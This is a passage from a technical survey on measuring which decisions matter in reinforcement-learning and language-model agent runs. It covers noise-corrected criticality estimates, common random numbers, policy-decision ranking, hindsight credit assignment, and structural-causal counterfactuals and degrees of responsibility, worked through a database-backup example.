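The rule also doesn't account for errors in the normal run. APE-X, one of the two training methods Grushin and colleagues used, adds noise to an agent's values even after training, so the agent may act differently when it returns to the same state. But they measured the normal reward only once, because the games are deterministic. If that run was unusually lucky, every estimated loss is too large by the same amount, and further trials don't reveal the error.

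The tolerance of 0.2 is in units of reward. In Pong it is a fifth of a point, but in the database task it is larger than the 0.12 that an agent without a backup loses when its script is chosen at random. Measuring this loss to within 0.02 would take about 3,400 normal rollouts and as many with a random script.

Grushin and colleagues applied the method to two agents in Pong and two in Beamrider, a shooting game. They measured one step in each of 1,000 games per agent, with n set to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. This required at least 240,000 disturbed rollouts and took about a week on a desktop computer with one graphics card, which is far too slow to supervise an agent as it acts. For one Beamrider agent, a single random action usually made little difference, while 16 in a row were usually enough to affect the score. One Pong agent sometimes stayed "confused" after the random actions ended and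 lost a second point, and in some cases this was more likely after 16 random actions than after 32.

### How a poor policy hides critical moments

In the database task, the script choice without a backup scores 0.12 at n = 1, while the backup choice scores zero because the agent already makes it by coin flip. At n = 2, the script choice is also random, and the probability of success falls from 0.91 to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. The script choice accounts for all of this 0.06 loss.

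The choice of text editor has no effect, but it scores 0.06 at n = 3 because the random actions then include the script. When n is above 1, true criticality describes a stretch of the task rather than the decision at its start.

The score for the backup choice depends on the agent's habits, although the choice itself stays the same:

| How often the agent makes a backup | Spread of action values | True criticality at n = 1 |
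|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Half the time | 0.18 | 0 |
| Never | 0.18 | −0.09 |

The agent that never makes a backup most needs supervision at this step, but it has the lowest score because a random action would improve its chance of success.

Grushin and colleagues acknowledge this problem. When a Beamrider agent's own actions lead to its destruction, true criticality is low just beforehand, because replacing those actions would do little harm. They expect a proxy based on the agent's learned values or action probabilities to stay high, since the agent will have learned from similar situations where it acted well. They use such a proxy to estimate an agent's safety margin, which is the number of random actions it can tolerate. They first described safety margins in *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Comparing the agent with an optimal policy would remove the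 problem in principle, but finding one may be harder than the original task. They leave a better definition to future work.

An analyst can avoid the problem by measuring each action separately and calculating the spread or the unweighted variance. For the backup choice, the spread is 0.18 whatever the agent's habits. But this requires a good estimate for every action, and averages from rollouts contain random errors, as learned values do.

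### Noise that looks like importance

If an analyst runs an action N times, the average return has a sampling variance of σ²(a)/N, where σ²(a) is the variance of the return after that action. If the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the two are about equally likely, σ²(a) is about 0.25. With ten rollouts, the standard error of the average is then √(0.25/10), or about 0.16.

A large set of equally good actions will therefore show a standard deviation of about 0.16 instead of zero, as large as the policy-weighted standard deviation of the script choice without a backup. The spread is also inflated, as it is by errors in learned values. For just two equally good actions, it averages about 0.18, the same as the true spread of the backup choice.

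If w(a) is the weight given to each action and the rollouts are independent, the expected size of the estimated variance is

true variance + Σ w(a) (1 − w(a)) σ²(a)/N.

With equal weights and ten rollouts per action, the database task gives these figures:

| Decision | True variance | Added by noise | Expected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text editor | 0 | 0.0041 | 0.0041 |
| Backup | 0.0081 | 0.0037 | 0.0118 |
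| Script, no backup | 0.0400 | 0.0085 | 0.0485 |
| Script, backup exists | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The editor choice appears half as important as the backup choice really is. Noise adds nothing to a decision's measured importance when every run succeeds, and it adds the most when the result is most uncertain, so it can change the ranking of decisions.

The remedy is to estimate σ²(a) from the variation among rollouts of the same action and subtract the noise term. Li warns that uncorrected estimates exaggerate importance most in noisy states with few rollouts. Li subtracts Σ π(a) σ²(a)/N, which leaves out the factor 1 − π(a). The omission makes little difference when there are many actions and each is unlikely, but with two equally likely actions, Li's correction subtracts twice the actual noise.

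A corrected estimate is right on average, but it can be negative when the true variance is small. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps its negative estimates. Replacing them with zeros would push the average up again. The experiment restored 64 saved states of a language-model agent in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and drew eight responses from the agent's own policy in each. In 47 of the states, all eight responses led to the same action, so the estimated variation was zero and there were no different actions to compare.

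When there are too many actions to try them all, the correction also affects how to allocate a limited number of rollouts. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation*, study the same calculation in computer models, where it measures how much an uncertain input affects the output. Without a correction, the analyst must keep increasing the number of rollouts per action to reduce the bias, and using eight times as many rollouts in total cuts the mean squared error by a factor of about four. With a correction they credit to Sun and colleagues (2011), the analyst can keep the number per action fixed and sample more actions, and the same increase in rollouts cuts the error by a factor of eight.

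Long tasks need many more rollouts if success is rare. Suppose an agent has two options, picks the right one half the time, and must then get 20 more choices right, each with probability 0.8. Any mistake ends the task in failure. Even after the right first choice, about 1.2% of rollouts succeed. By Li's formula, it takes about 340 rollouts of that choice to bring the standard error down to the size of its advantage. Branching from a saved state doesn't remove the need for so many rollouts, because each branch still has to get through all the later choices.

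### Giving both branches the same luck

Some of the difference between two branches is due to one being luckier than the other. An analyst can reduce it by using the same random numbers in both, a technique that statisticians call common random numbers. Schulman and colleagues used it in their branching rollouts. The variance of the difference between two returns is

Var(G₁ − G₂) = Var(G₁) + Var(G₂) − 2 Cov(G₁, G₂).

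The covariance is zero if the branches are independent. If the same random events tend to help or hurt both branches, the covariance is positive, which reduces the variance of the difference without changing its expected value.

In the database task, suppose that one random number between 0 and 1 determines whether a script works. Script X fails if the number is below 0.1, and script Y fails if it is below 0.5. The two branches also share the random numbers behind the agent's later choices. The variance of the difference between one pair of rollouts is then:

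| Decision | Independent random numbers | Shared random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Text editor | 0.164 | 0 |
| Backup | 0.148 | 0.148 |
| Script, no backup | 0.34 | 0.24 |

The number of rollouts needed for a given accuracy is proportional to this variance. For the script choice, sharing reduces that number by about 30%. It doesn't help with the backup choice, because a run with a backup succeeds regardless of luck. With the editors, sharing makes both branches end identically every time, so the false importance disappears.

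*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulated firefighting. The experiment removed one agent's fire-suppression action at a time and compared the results with and without it over 256 random draws. In 196 of the 256 cases, the difference in reward didn't vary when both branches used the same draws. In 76 of those cases this was inevitable, because removing the action left the combined suppression effort unchanged. In the other 120, the removal changed that effort, but its effect on the reward was the same in every draw.

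Shared random numbers require a different noise correction. The usual correction assumes that errors in the estimated values are independent, so it subtracts noise that sharing has already removed. For the editor choice, it would turn a correct estimate of zero into a negative number. For two equally weighted actions, the noise to subtract is the variance of the paired differences divided by 4N.

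Sharing random numbers between branches must also leave each branch with the right probabilities. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) states this condition for language-model agents and adds that the future random numbers must be independent of the draw that produced the original action.

Starting both branches from the same random seed is often not enough to give them the same chance events. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) gives the example of a simulated epidemic. Without a vaccine, the first random number infects person 1, the second sets that person's incubation time and the third decides whether person 2 is infected. If a vaccine protects person 1, the program needs no incubation time, so it uses the second number for person 2 instead of the third. Vaccinating person 1 can then appear to infect or protect person 2, although the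 model contains no link between them. The average over many runs is still correct.

Buffalo and colleagues propose calculating each random number from the seed and the name of the event, such as "infection, person 2", so that skipping one event doesn't change the random numbers for the others. In *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) found that matching random numbers to events cut the number of simulations needed for a given accuracy more than tenfold in some applications.

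Sharing random numbers also works when the randomness comes from a language model choosing its next word. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) needed up to 75% fewer samples to compare models this way. They compared different models answering the same questions. Two actions by one agent lead to texts that differ from the moment the branches split, so the saving may be different.

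Matching events requires deciding which events are the same. Suppose a patient has a scheduled examination in both branches, but with a different nurse in each. Buffalo and colleagues point out that the random number for infection could be tied to the appointment, in which case both branches share it, or to the particular patient and nurse, in which case they don't. This choice doesn't affect the average effect over many rollouts, but it can change the answer to whether this patient would have escaped infection in this run.

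## Inferring influence from recorded runs

When a task can't be restarted from a chosen step, an analyst can compare whole runs and look for choices that are associated with good or bad outcomes. Some researchers override the agent at random, which makes the comparison more reliable. Others use only the runs that the agent produces by itself.

### Replacing decisions at random

Software testers face a similar problem when a program works on some inputs and fails on others. They record which lines of the program each test executes, then look first at the lines executed by many failing tests and few passing ones. This technique is called spectrum-based fault localization.

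Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking Policy Decisions*, adapted it to find the states where an agent's decisions matter most:

1. Choose a default action, such as repeating the previous action, and a condition for passing, such as a score above some level.
2. Run the task from the beginning. At each new state, replace the agent's choice with the default action with a fixed probability, the mutation rate. If the state comes up again in the same run, treat it the same way.
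3. Record whether the run passed and which states had the default action.
4. After many runs, calculate a score for each state from four counts: passes and failures with the agent's own action, and passes and failures with the default.

Take an agent in the database task that always opens the first editor, makes a backup and runs script X. The default is the other option each time. With a mutation rate of 0.5, 400 runs give these counts on average:

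| Decision | Own action: pass / fail | Default: pass / fail | Ochiai score | Difference in pass rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text editor | 170 / 30 | 170 / 30 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Backup | 200 / 0 | 140 / 60 | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| Script, no backup | 90 / 10 | 50 / 50 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Script, backup exists | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 0.71 | 0 |

The Ochiai score is one of the four formulas that Pouget and colleagues borrowed:

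score = own passes / √((own passes + default passes) × (own passes + own failures)).

For the backup, this is 200 / √(340 × 200), or 0.77. (The paper prints the formula as testers use it, with a high score for a suspected cause of failure. Passes and failures have to trade places for a high score to identify a decision worth keeping.)

The two decisions that matter score highest, but only by a small margin and in the wrong order. Another of the four formulas, own passes minus own failures, does worse. It gives 100 to the script choice when a backup exists, even though that choice has no effect, and only 80 to the script choice when there is no backup.

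Subtracting the two pass rates avoids both errors. This difference is an average treatment effect, which a medical trial estimates by comparing patients who did and didn't receive a drug. In *Causal policy ranking*, McNamee and Chockler (2021) used a measure of this kind, the expected return with the agent's action minus the expected return with a random one. On 20 maze tasks with lava to avoid, this measure did about as well as the fault-localization scores. They prefer it to those scores because it is easier to interpret.

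The difference still depends on what happens in the rest of the run. This agent always runs script X, so skipping the backup would normally lower its result by only 0.10. The table shows 0.30 because the script was also replaced in half the runs. A mutation rate of 0.1 lowers the figure to 0.14, but then only a tenth of the runs show what happens without a backup. Pouget and colleagues set the rate by hand.

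### How many decisions an agent can do without

Pouget and colleagues tested their rankings by pruning. They kept the agent's own actions only in the highest-ranked states, used the default everywhere else, and restored more states until the agent recovered 90% of its original score. At each point, they took the best result from the four formulas. A random ranking served as a comparison:

| Task | States restored | States restored, random ranking | Steps using the agent's own action |
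|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid (a maze) | 49% | 99% | 76% |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 31% | 65% | 22% |
| Pong | 21% | 79% | 42% |
| Krull | 75% | 99% | 35% |
| Space Invaders | 30% | 100% | 93% |

The last column better shows how many decisions the agent can do without, because a few states can account for most of a run. In Space Invaders, the pruned agent used the default in 70% of states but in only 7% of its steps. The pruned agent reached the 90% mark in 17 of the 23 Atari games tested, and in 13 of those it needed the original agent's action in at least 84% of steps. In the other six games, restoring the original agent's action in every ranked state wasn't enough to reach the mark, because the test runs had missed too many states.

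A state's high rank also doesn't mean that a weak agent is likely to make a mistake there. In CartPole, a good policy and a poor one chose the same action in 80% of the top-ranked tenth of states. Most of their disagreements were in lower-ranked states.

Ranking states one at a time can miss decisions that work together. If an agent makes two backups and either one is enough to recover from a failure, replacing one backup decision has no effect, but replacing both removes the protection. Levin and Chockler (2023), in *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking*, therefore rank groups of states. They collect sets of states where keeping the agent's actions was enough for success, and sets where replacing them led to failure. They use principal component analysis, which finds variables that vary together, to find states that recur in the same sets. They then run the agent with its own actions in one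 group at a time and rank the groups by the reward.

In Bowling and Krull, clustering recovered most of the reward with noticeably fewer states than the fault-localization ranking. Levin and Chockler chose these games because they suited the method. In many other games, clustering beat only one of its two main alternatives, the fault-localization ranking and a ranking of states by how often they occur. The frequency ranking did about as well as clustering in Bowling when measured by steps.

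### Steps that change a prediction

An analyst who has only records of finished runs can train a model to predict the return and see which steps change its prediction. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) trained a recurrent neural network, which processes a run one step at a time, to predict the final return at every step. The credit for a step is the new prediction minus the previous one. The initial prediction plus all the credits equals the final prediction, because the intermediate predictions cancel.

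Suppose the original, randomly choosing database agent skips the backup, runs script Y and fails. A perfect predictor would start at 0.91, stay there after the choice of editor, and then fall to 0.82, 0.5 and finally 0. The credits are 0 for the editor, −0.09 for skipping the backup, −0.32 for choosing script Y and −0.5 for the script's failure. The first three are the advantages of the agent's choices, and the last is bad luck.

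Luck and choice are not always in separate steps. If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, the change from one action value to the next is

q(s_t, a_t) − q(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) = A(s_t, a_t) + [v(s_t) − q(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1})].

RUDDER's credit combines the advantage, which measures the current choice, with the term in brackets, which measures how lucky the environment's response to the previous choice was. Over many visits to a state, differences in average credit between its actions match differences in their action values, but the credits from a single run don't separate the effect of the choice from luck.

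The network can also fail to credit a decision whose result is still visible later. If the final state shows whether a backup exists, the network can predict the return from that state alone, and the backup decision gets no credit. Arjona-Medina and colleagues reduce this problem by giving the network the change from each state to the next instead of the full state. Prediction errors can still produce credit where nothing important happened. The network also needs runs with different returns. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) starts training its version only after the stored runs include at least two.

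When Arjona-Medina and colleagues used the credits as rewards to train agents on 52 Atari games, the agents learned faster than a standard method in 32 games and finished with higher scores in 29. These results show that the credits can help training, but not that they are accurate.

*EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses a model that is easier to interpret. Its last stage is a linear regression with one weight per time step, and these weights serve as importance scores. In the basic version, the weights are the same for every run, so step 140 gets the same score in every game. This makes most sense if games follow a similar schedule.

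The EDGE paper tested its scores by making the agent act randomly at the 30 highest-ranked steps. In Pong, this lowered the agent's win rate by 65 percentage points, compared with 20 when RUDDER chose the steps. In two contests between simulated robots, EDGE's lead over the next-best method was one or two points, which is within the variation between repeated experiments.

*Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (Liu, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) uses only video and returns, with no record of the agent's actions. One network predicts the return, and another gives each frame a weight between 0 and 1. Training pushes the second network to keep few frames, chosen so that the return can be predicted well from them but not from the rest. In a maze with a locked door, the network's choices matched hand-labeled critical states with an F1 score of 80%, a measure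 that penalizes both missed states and false alarms.

Liu and colleagues repeated the Pong test and added a control in which the frames were chosen at random. Random actions at 30 such frames cut the win rate by 55 points, compared with 78 for the frames their detector chose. If the two experiments are comparable, random actions at EDGE's steps cut the win rate by only about ten points more than at randomly chosen frames, and random actions at RUDDER's steps cut it by much less than at randomly chosen frames.

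The detector's performance depended heavily on its training data. When it was trained on one agent's games and tested on unfamiliar agents, the frames it selected cut their win rates by 31 to 40 points, less than the 50 to 63 points for random frames. Training it on several agents' games increased the drop to between 77 and 85 points.

A step can also predict the outcome without containing an important decision. Once the ball has passed the paddle in Pong, it is easy to predict that the agent will lose the point, but no action can prevent it. In one lost game, EDGE gave the highest importance to the last few steps, when the agent missed the ball. The mistake that left the paddle out of position may have come earlier.

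### Working backward from the outcome

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, start from the outcome and ask how likely it is that the agent took a particular action. They write h(a|s, z) for the probability that the agent took action a in state s, given that the run's return was z. Dividing it by the policy's probability π(a|s) gives the hindsight ratio. By Bayes' rule,

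h(a|s, z) / π(a|s) = P(z|s, a) / P(z|s).

The ratio is above 1 if the action made the outcome more likely, below 1 if less likely, and 1 if the action made no difference.

The link to the advantage takes one more step. The action value q(s, a) is the sum of z × P(z|s, a) over all possible returns, and the state value v(s) is the sum of z × P(z|s). Subtracting one from the other and substituting the ratio gives

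A(s, a) = Σ z P(z|s) [h(a|s, z)/π(a|s) − 1].

If the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, only the successes contribute:

A(s, a) = v(s) [h(a|s, success)/π(a|s) − 1].

Without a backup, the original database agent runs script Y 20% of the time and succeeds in 82% of all runs. Script Y accounts for 0.10 / 0.82, or about 12.2%, of the successes. Dividing this by 20% gives a ratio of 0.61, so the advantage is 0.82 × (0.61 − 1) = −0.32, which matches the figure calculated from the action values. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) uses this relationship to train language-model agents on long tasks.

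The calculation needs enough runs that pass through the state, but no replays. Like the advantage itself, it misses decisions the agent always makes the same way.

Harutyunyan and colleagues also calculate the ratio for later states instead of the whole return. They then weight each later reward by the ratio for the state where it occurs. If an action didn't affect the chance of reaching that state, the reward drops out of the action's advantage. In one test, the agent's first choice determined whether the final reward was good or bad, with random rewards in between. The state-based version performed best under this noise. The return-based version did no better than a standard method, because the noise was part of the return.

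The state version works only if the recorded states show the difference the action made. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) gives an example in which the first of 100 choices leads to either a test of skill or a coin flip. Both branches end with the same observation, and hindsight credit assignment fails to learn which branch is better.

### Taking luck out of the credit

Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Alice, who plays soccer badly with strangers but wins because her teammate Megan is excellent. A standard learning method would reinforce everything Alice did. Megan's skill was unknown before the game, but it is clear afterward and Alice didn't cause it, so someone judging Alice's play can take it into account. Alice deserves little credit because her team was likely to win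 anyway with Megan playing.

Their method gives an action the credit

G − V(s, Φ),

where G is the return, Φ is information from later in the run, and V(s, Φ) is the expected return given the state and that information. If Φ is independent of the action in that state, the average credit for each action still equals its advantage. The squared credit is also no larger on average than without Φ, so there is less noise.

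In the database task, Φ could be the random number that determines whether a script works. The agent has no backup and chooses script X 80% of the time:

| Random number | Expected success | Credit for script X | Credit for script Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 (both fail) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 (only X works) | 0.8 | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| Above 0.5 (both work) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The choice matters only in the middle row, which applies to 40% of runs. When script X fails, script Y would have failed too, so the choice gets no blame. The average credits equal the scripts' advantages, which are 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 for script X and 0.4 × (−0.8) = −0.32 for script Y. The average squared credit falls from 0.148 to 0.064.

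Real logs seldom contain such a number, so Mesnard and colleagues train a network to extract Φ from the run. Φ must help predict the return without helping a second network guess the action. For example, if Φ contains an error message that only script Y produces, the expected return already reflects the choice of script, and the credit for that choice shrinks toward zero. In a simple test with very little random noise, enough information about the action leaked into Φ to make their method perform worse than a standard one.

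The new method did better on a task where an agent had to pick up a key, collect apples in a second room and then open a door for a reward of 1. Each apple was worth 1 or 10, depending on the run, which made the value of the key hard to notice. The new method solved the task quickly and consistently, while a standard method needed about 3 billion steps before it opened the door 80% of the time. Both versions of hindsight credit assignment did worse than the new method and struggled even when every apple was worth 1.

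### When recorded runs mislead

Suppose human operators, rather than the agent, decide when to make backups. Half of their database changes are risky and half are routine. Without a backup, 40% of risky changes and 2% of routine ones fail, and a backup halves both rates. The operators back up 90% of the risky changes and 10% of the routine ones. In their logs, 18% of changes with a backup fail, compared with 6% of those without, so backups appear to triple the failure rate even though they halve it for both kinds of change.

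This is confounding, because the risk of the change affects both the decision and the outcome. The hindsight ratio has the same problem, since backups are about 1.5 times as common among failures as among all changes. *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2022) explains that observing a variable's value also gives information about its causes, while setting the value from outside does not. If the log recorded the risk of each change, we could solve the problem by comparing risky changes only with other risky changes, and routine changes only with other routine ones.

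Random replacement avoids this problem without such a record. Pouget and colleagues, McNamee and Chockler, and Levin and Chockler all choose at random where to override the agent, so the default action is no more common in difficult situations than in easy ones.

The hindsight methods rely on the agent's own randomness instead. This works if the recorded state includes everything that influenced the choice and all the runs come from the same policy. Runs from different stages of training can violate the second condition. If later versions of an agent prefer one text editor and are also better at everything else, the editor will seem to improve the results. The return predictors don't correct for this, since they learn whatever predicts the outcome.

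An agent's own runs provide no evidence about the effects of actions it never takes, and little about those it rarely takes. An action with a probability of 0.001 appears about ten times in 10,000 visits to a state, which is too few to estimate a small effect. Randomly replacing the agent's choices with a default action can force such an action to occur, but this tests only the default the analyst has chosen.

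Harutyunyan and colleagues have a second formula for the advantage, which averages (1 − π/h) × z over only the runs that took the action. It can be wrong even for common actions if some outcomes never follow them. Suppose success scores 0 and failure scores −1 in the original database task. Every run with a backup then scores 0, so the formula gives the backup an advantage of zero instead of 0.09. Their theorem excludes this case by requiring that every possible return can follow the action. The formula derived earlier averages over all runs from the state and gives the correct value.

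**Decisions that always occur together** are also hard to separate. If an agent makes a backup and tests its script when it is being careful, and otherwise does neither, we can estimate the combined effect from its logs but not how much each precaution contributes. Guo and colleagues present strongly correlated steps as a group. Random replacement can separate the two precautions because it overrides each one independently, producing some runs with only one of them.

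## Causal responsibility for an outcome that has occurred

The measures so far describe what a choice tends to do across many possible runs. After a failure, an analyst may want to know whether a particular choice caused it.

Suppose the original database agent opened the first editor, skipped the backup and ran script Y, and the change failed. A backup would certainly have saved this run, but we can't tell from the scripts' failure rates alone whether script X would have.

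### Keeping the luck and changing the action

A structural causal model of a decision process has one equation for the agent and one for the environment:

A_t = π(S_t, V_t)

S_{t+1} = f(S_t, A_t, U_t)

Here S_t is the state at step t, A_t is the action, V_t is the noise behind the agent's choice and U_t is the noise behind the environment's response. The functions are deterministic, so knowing all the noise is enough to calculate the whole run. In the database task, the environment's noise consists of two facts about each change, whether script X would work on it and whether script Y would.

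Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, use such a model to ask what would have happened in a recorded run. The calculation has three steps, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl named abduction, action and prediction:

1. **Infer the noise.** Find the values of the noise that could have produced the run, and how likely each one is. The failed run shows that script Y doesn't work on this change.
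2. **Change the action.** Replace the equation for the action with a fixed alternative, such as "make a backup".
3. **Recompute.** Solve the later equations again with the inferred noise, including those for the agent's later choices.

An ordinary replay from a saved step leaves out the inference and draws new luck, so it can mislead an analyst about a single run. If the analyst redraws either the failed run's choice of editor or its backup decision, and lets everything afterward happen afresh, the run fails only 9% of the time. Compared with the failure that occurred, the irrelevant editor choice seems to matter as much as the backup decision. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) proves that the same thing happens in every run of a simple four-step task. If the analyst instead keeps the failed run's own luck, redrawing the editor choice changes nothing, while redrawing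 the backup decision prevents the failure half the time.

A step can influence the outcome through separate paths and still have an overall effect of zero, even with the luck held fixed. In Mahale's task, the agent retrieves a value of 0 or 1. Half of the final score comes directly from this value, and half comes from a tool that copies the value 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise. When the tool reverses it, the two effects cancel, and the score is 0.5 whichever value the agent retrieved.

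### What the success rates leave open

To find out whether script X would have saved the failed run, we need to know how often the two scripts fail on the same changes. Their separate failure rates, 10% and 50%, are compatible with several answers:

| How the failures are related | Changes on which both scripts fail | Chance that script X would have saved this run |
|---|---|---|
| Script X fails only where script Y does | 10% | 0.8 |
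| The failures are independent | 5% | 0.9 |
| The scripts never fail on the same change | 0% | 1 |

Script Y fails on half of all changes, so each figure in the last column is 1 minus twice the figure to its left. The agent runs only one script on each change, and its records would look the same in all three cases. More runs would give more precise failure rates but would not narrow the 0.8 to 1 range.

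A replay can sometimes show whether a different decision would have changed the outcome. If script Y failed because of a damaged table, restoring the database and running script X shows what X would have done with that table. If Y failed because of a network fault partway through, the replay runs under new network conditions and gives little evidence of what X would have done under the original ones.

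Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derive the general range. They define the probability of necessity as the chance that an outcome would not have occurred without a suspected cause, given that both did occur. Let f_Y and f_X be the failure rates of the two scripts. If nothing influences both the choice of script and the outcome, the probability that running script Y was necessary for the failure lies between

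max(0, f_Y − f_X) / f_Y and min(f_Y, 1 − f_X) / f_Y.

With f_Y = 0.5 and f_X = 0.1, these bounds are 0.8 and 1. No method can tighten them without a further assumption. One such assumption is monotonicity, which here means that script X works wherever script Y does. Under it, the value equals the lower bound, 0.8.

Courts have often held a defendant responsible when an exposure more than doubles the risk of harm. Tian and Pearl point out that the lower bound then exceeds one half, so the harm was more probably than not due to the exposure. Script Y multiplies the risk of failure by five, which is above this threshold.

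The range can also be useless. Suppose the run had failed with script X, and the analyst wanted to know whether it would have succeeded with script Y. The bounds are then 0 and 1, because script Y might fail on every change that makes script X fail, or on none of them.

### Gumbel-max models

Monotonicity applies when there are two outcomes, but a step in a real task can lead to many different states. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four, in which the run went to state 2:

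| Next state | Probability after the actual action | Probability after the alternative | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.5 |

One way to generate these probabilities is to lay the states end to end along a line from 0 to 1, giving each a length equal to its probability, and pick a random point. If the states are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, every point that leads to state 2 after the actual action leads to state 3 after the alternative. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, every such point leads to state 4 after the alternative. Both models fit any possible data equally well, but when the actual action led to state 2, they always give different outcomes for the alternative.

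The answer "state 3" is odd because the alternative action makes state 3 less likely and leaves the probability of state 2 unchanged. Oberst and Sontag exclude such answers with a condition they call counterfactual stability. The outcome can change from the observed state to another only if the alternative action multiplies the other state's probability by a larger factor than the observed state's. In the example, only states 2 and 4 remain possible outcomes.

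They then propose a model that always meets this condition. For each possible next state j, it draws an independent random number g_j from a Gumbel distribution, which has a long upper tail. The process moves to the state with the largest value of

log p_j + g_j,

where p_j is the state's probability. This reproduces the original probabilities exactly. For a counterfactual, the analyst infers the g_j that fit the observed step, keeps them and substitutes the new probabilities. In the example, the run would have stayed in state 2 with probability 0.77 and gone to state 4 with probability 0.23.

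With only two outcomes, counterfactual stability implies monotonicity, so a Gumbel-max model gives 0.8 for the failed database run. That may be reasonable if script Y is an older version of script X with more bugs. If different people wrote the scripts in different ways, there is little reason to expect script X to work wherever script Y does. Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that data cannot distinguish their model from any other with the same probabilities, so the 0.8 figure depends on a judgment about the mechanism.

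Some researchers instead calculate a range over all compatible models. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) reports that these ranges are often very wide or run from 0 to 1, and that the uncertainty compounds over steps. To narrow them, it adds counterfactual stability and a form of monotonicity, but this brings back assumptions that data can't test.

The probabilities are also uncertain when they are estimated from a limited number of runs. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) gives bounds that allow for both problems. If we knew each script's failure rate only to within 5 percentage points, the lower bound for the failed run would drop from 0.8 to 0.67.

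Lally and colleagues use their bounds to find the fewest changed actions that would have led to a good enough expected return under every model they allow. With exact failure rates, making a backup would have guaranteed success in the failed run, but switching to script X would not have. If an expected success rate of 0.75 is enough, either change would have worked.

A counterfactual can also be wrong because the model of the environment is wrong. Oberst and Sontag showed this with 1,000 simulated patients with sepsis. They trained a treatment policy on records that left out blood glucose and diabetes. Standard evaluation methods rated it above the policy that had treated the patients, although it was worse. In about 10% of cases, the counterfactual model predicted that a patient who had died would probably have lived under the new policy. Inspecting one of these cases revealed that the new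 policy would have mistakenly stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low.

### But-for causes and actual causes

Once a model and its noise are settled, the simplest definition of a cause is the but-for test used in law. An action is a but-for cause of an outcome if a different action would have prevented it. In the failed run, skipping the backup is certainly a but-for cause. The probability that running script Y is one lies between 0.8 and 1, and opening the editor is not one.

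The test fails when something else would have produced the same result. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so her throw does not qualify as a cause under the test, although most people would call it the cause.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, handles such cases by holding some facts fixed. A set of events is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

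1. The events and the outcome both happened.
2. Changing the events would have prevented the outcome, provided that we may hold some other variables at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw is a cause. No similar choice of facts makes Billy's throw a cause.

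This works only if the model includes a variable for whose rock hit the bottle. If the model records just the two throws and the broken glass, Suzy and Billy are interchangeable, and the cause is both throws together. An agent's log has the same limitation if it records two commands to delete a file but not which one succeeded. Halpern writes that there is no convincing way to prove a definition of causality right, and that one can at most show it is useful.

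### Degrees of responsibility

Being a cause is all or nothing, but responsibility seems to come in degrees. A voter in an 11-0 election had less to do with the result than a voter on the winning side of a 6-5 election. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define an event's degree of responsibility as

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on the event. An event that is not a cause has a degree of zero. At 6-5, a single changed vote reverses the result, so k is 0 and each winning voter has a degree of 1. At 11-0, five other people would have to switch sides before one more vote could decide the election, so each voter has a degree of 1/6.

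These degrees add up to 6 in the close election and 11/6 in the unanimous one, so they are not shares of a fixed total. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that the degree of responsibility does not behave like a probability, even though it lies between 0 and 1. In the failed database run, skipping the backup has a degree of 1. Running script Y also has a degree of 1 if script X would have worked, and 0 otherwise.

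Suzy's throw has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because whether the bottle shatters depends on her throw once Billy's is removed. Billy's throw has a degree of zero. The same applies to redundant precautions. If an agent makes two backups and restores its data from one of them, the backup it used has a degree of 1/2 and the other has a degree of zero, even though either would have worked equally well.

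Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility from blame, which depends on what the agent knew or should have known. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. One rifle has live bullets and the others have blanks, but nobody knows which one is live. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. All ten have a degree of blame of 1/10, which is the degree of responsibility each should have expected before firing.

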